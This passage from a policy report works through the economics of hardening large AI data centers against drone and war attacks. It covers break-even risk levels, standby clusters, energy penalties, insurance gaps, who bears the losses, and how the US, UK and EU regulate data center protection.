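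If an attack with small drones destroyed one of 20 equal halls at the $30 billion site, the loss would be $1.5 billion. A $3 million system that stopped half of such attacks would break even over five years if the chance of an attack were 0.08% a year, or one attack in 1,250 years. At ten times the price, it would break even at 0.8% a year. A $20 million perimeter that lasted ten years and stopped half of equally damaging ground attacks would break even at 0.27% a year. Guards and operators would add to both costs.

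The assumed success rate is too high for the United States, where only certain government agencies may jam or shoot down drones. A private system there can detect a drone and raise the alarm, which gives staff time to take cover and perhaps save a checkpoint. If that prevents 5% of the damage, the $3 million system breaks even at 0.8% a year.

An idle standby cluster is a much worse investment. Half a gigawatt of standby capacity costs about $4.25 billion a year at Epoch AI's rate, or a little less with the chips switched off. If the main site were lost and took two years to replace, the standby would supply one gigawatt-year, worth $12 billion at the ordinary rent. The standby therefore breaks even only if the yearly chance of losing the main site is at least 35%.

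Valuing the compute at the short-notice price of $50 billion lowers the break-even to 8.5%, but only by ignoring the rent the idle chips could have earned. That rent would be $25 billion a year, and counting it raises the break-even to 50%. The price of compute cancels out, so chips kept idle for a disaster pay only if disasters happen about once per rebuilding period, which here is two years. A government might still want a particular training run finished on time at any price, but for everyone else the working standby described earlier makes more sense.

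### Energy penalties as a yearly cost

Some protection uses extra energy for as long as the site runs. Adding a yearly energy cost E changes the rule to

$$p \times L > \frac{C}{T} + E$$

The underground design described earlier needs 21 MW for pumps and fans because of its long pipes and protected air intakes. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, running them all year costs about $15 million, which raises the break-even in the main example only from 2.5% to 2.6%. If the design also needs chillers that draw 200 MW all year, the combined cost rises to $161 million and the break-even to 3.2%.

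Where the grid connection limits the size of the site, the penalty is larger than the electricity bill. Those 221 MW could otherwise supply about 194 MW of computing hardware and its cooling. The owner forgoes roughly $680 million a year in rent at the ordinary rate, after subtracting the cost of owning the hardware. E should also include losses in batteries and idling equipment.

### Why owners and governments reach different answers

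Insurance normally gives owners a reason to invest in safety, because an insurer can charge less for a building with sprinklers. However, a broker at Gallagher told Forbes that almost all data center policies exclude military conflict, so the owner bears the whole loss from war damage. That ought to encourage hardening, but no insurer inspects the site, sets a standard or offers a discount.

Often no single company bears the whole loss either. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, AI companies increasingly lease sites from developers and funds, which are financed by banks and private lenders. SpaceX's tenants can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A tenant who can leave that soon has little reason to pay for a roof that will last 40 years, and the landlord recovers the cost only if tenants will pay more for a protected hall.

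Much of the harm from an outage falls on people outside these contracts. Amazon refunded its affected customers' March charges, at an estimated cost of $150 million, but that did not repay people whose bank or delivery service had stopped. If the yearly risk is 1%, the $3 billion of protection in the example saves the owner an expected $1.2 billion over five years, so the owner will not buy it. If the protection would spare the country as a whole a loss of $80 billion (another assumption), the expected saving is $4 billion, which is more than the protection costs. A subsidy of $1.8 billion would cover the difference between the cost and the owner's expected saving.

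As with underground halls, any hardening that slows construction costs more because of the delay. SpaceX sells large clusters three to five months ahead, and customers pay heavily for that speed. If hardening delays a gigawatt site by three months, the owner loses $3 billion in revenue at the ordinary rent. That is as much as the protection costs, so the break-even doubles to 5%. The loss is somewhat smaller if the owner can also postpone buying the chips. A government that cares about the next decade may accept a delay that would ruin the owner's plan.

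Owners can also spend more on protection than makes sense for the country as a whole. If an enemy has a 10% yearly chance of attacking one of ten similar sites, each site faces a 1% risk. When one owner hardens, the enemy can pick another site, as reportedly happened with Ukraine's transformers. The other nine sites then face a risk of about 1.1% each, and the country is no safer. Protection still helps the country if it diverts attacks from the most valuable sites to lesser ones, or if it is strong enough to make the whole attack pointless. Air defense that covers a region avoids shifting attacks among the sites inside it, but private companies can rarely buy it.

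### Who requires protection, and who pays

Owners of US data centers largely decide for themselves how well to protect them. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security rules specific to data centers. CISA had planned to study how data center failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown halted the work. In June, Udinmwen warned in *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (2026) that a law on the security of the government's own data centers would soon lapse with no replacement in sight.

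The voluntary standards mostly cover information security. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the main ones, including the US government's catalog of controls (NIST SP 800-53), the international standard ISO 27001 and the SOC 2 audits that cloud customers often request. It found that many of their controls are still essential at an AI site. But the standards lack agreed terms for events such as the sabotage of a training run, rely on inspection points that the networks between AI chips don't have, and rarely deal adequately with the signals that equipment emits unintentionally. None specifies how large an explosion a wall must withstand. The foundation recommends extending SP 800-53 to AI sites until someone writes a dedicated standard.

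Legal status differs from place to place:

| Jurisdiction | Status of data centers | What it means for physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Part of the information technology sector, which the government counts as critical, with no sector of their own | Advice and information sharing; no general duty to harden |
| United Kingdom | Critical national infrastructure, announced in 2024 | Priority in national planning; new cybersecurity rules under discussion in 2026 |
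| European Union | Listed in Annex I of the NIS2 directive | Duties to manage cybersecurity risks, including in the physical surroundings of the systems |

Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* describes the British and European measures. NIS2 applies to companies that provide data center services to others, and its preamble excludes sites that a company runs only for its own use. A laboratory that trained its models on its own European campus might therefore be exempt from those particular duties.

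Proposals in 2026 have asked for planning more than for money. At a House hearing in April, witnesses urged the federal government to do more to recognize and prevent attacks on data centers. Jabbour wants governments to plan for the loss of several sites in one region, and to let companies move data abroad temporarily in a defined emergency. Letting companies do this would cost far less than a bunker, and it would have helped a UAE insurance platform that needed a regulator's approval before it could move its work abroad.

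No American, British or EU program appears to pay for hardening commercial AI sites. The US and British governments already back terrorism insurance, and could offer similar cover for war damage to owners who meet a protection standard. Public money is easier to get where the state controls the asset. Ukraine's state-owned grid company builds shelters around its own transformers, and in the UAE the officials reviewing the AI campus are close to the company leading it.
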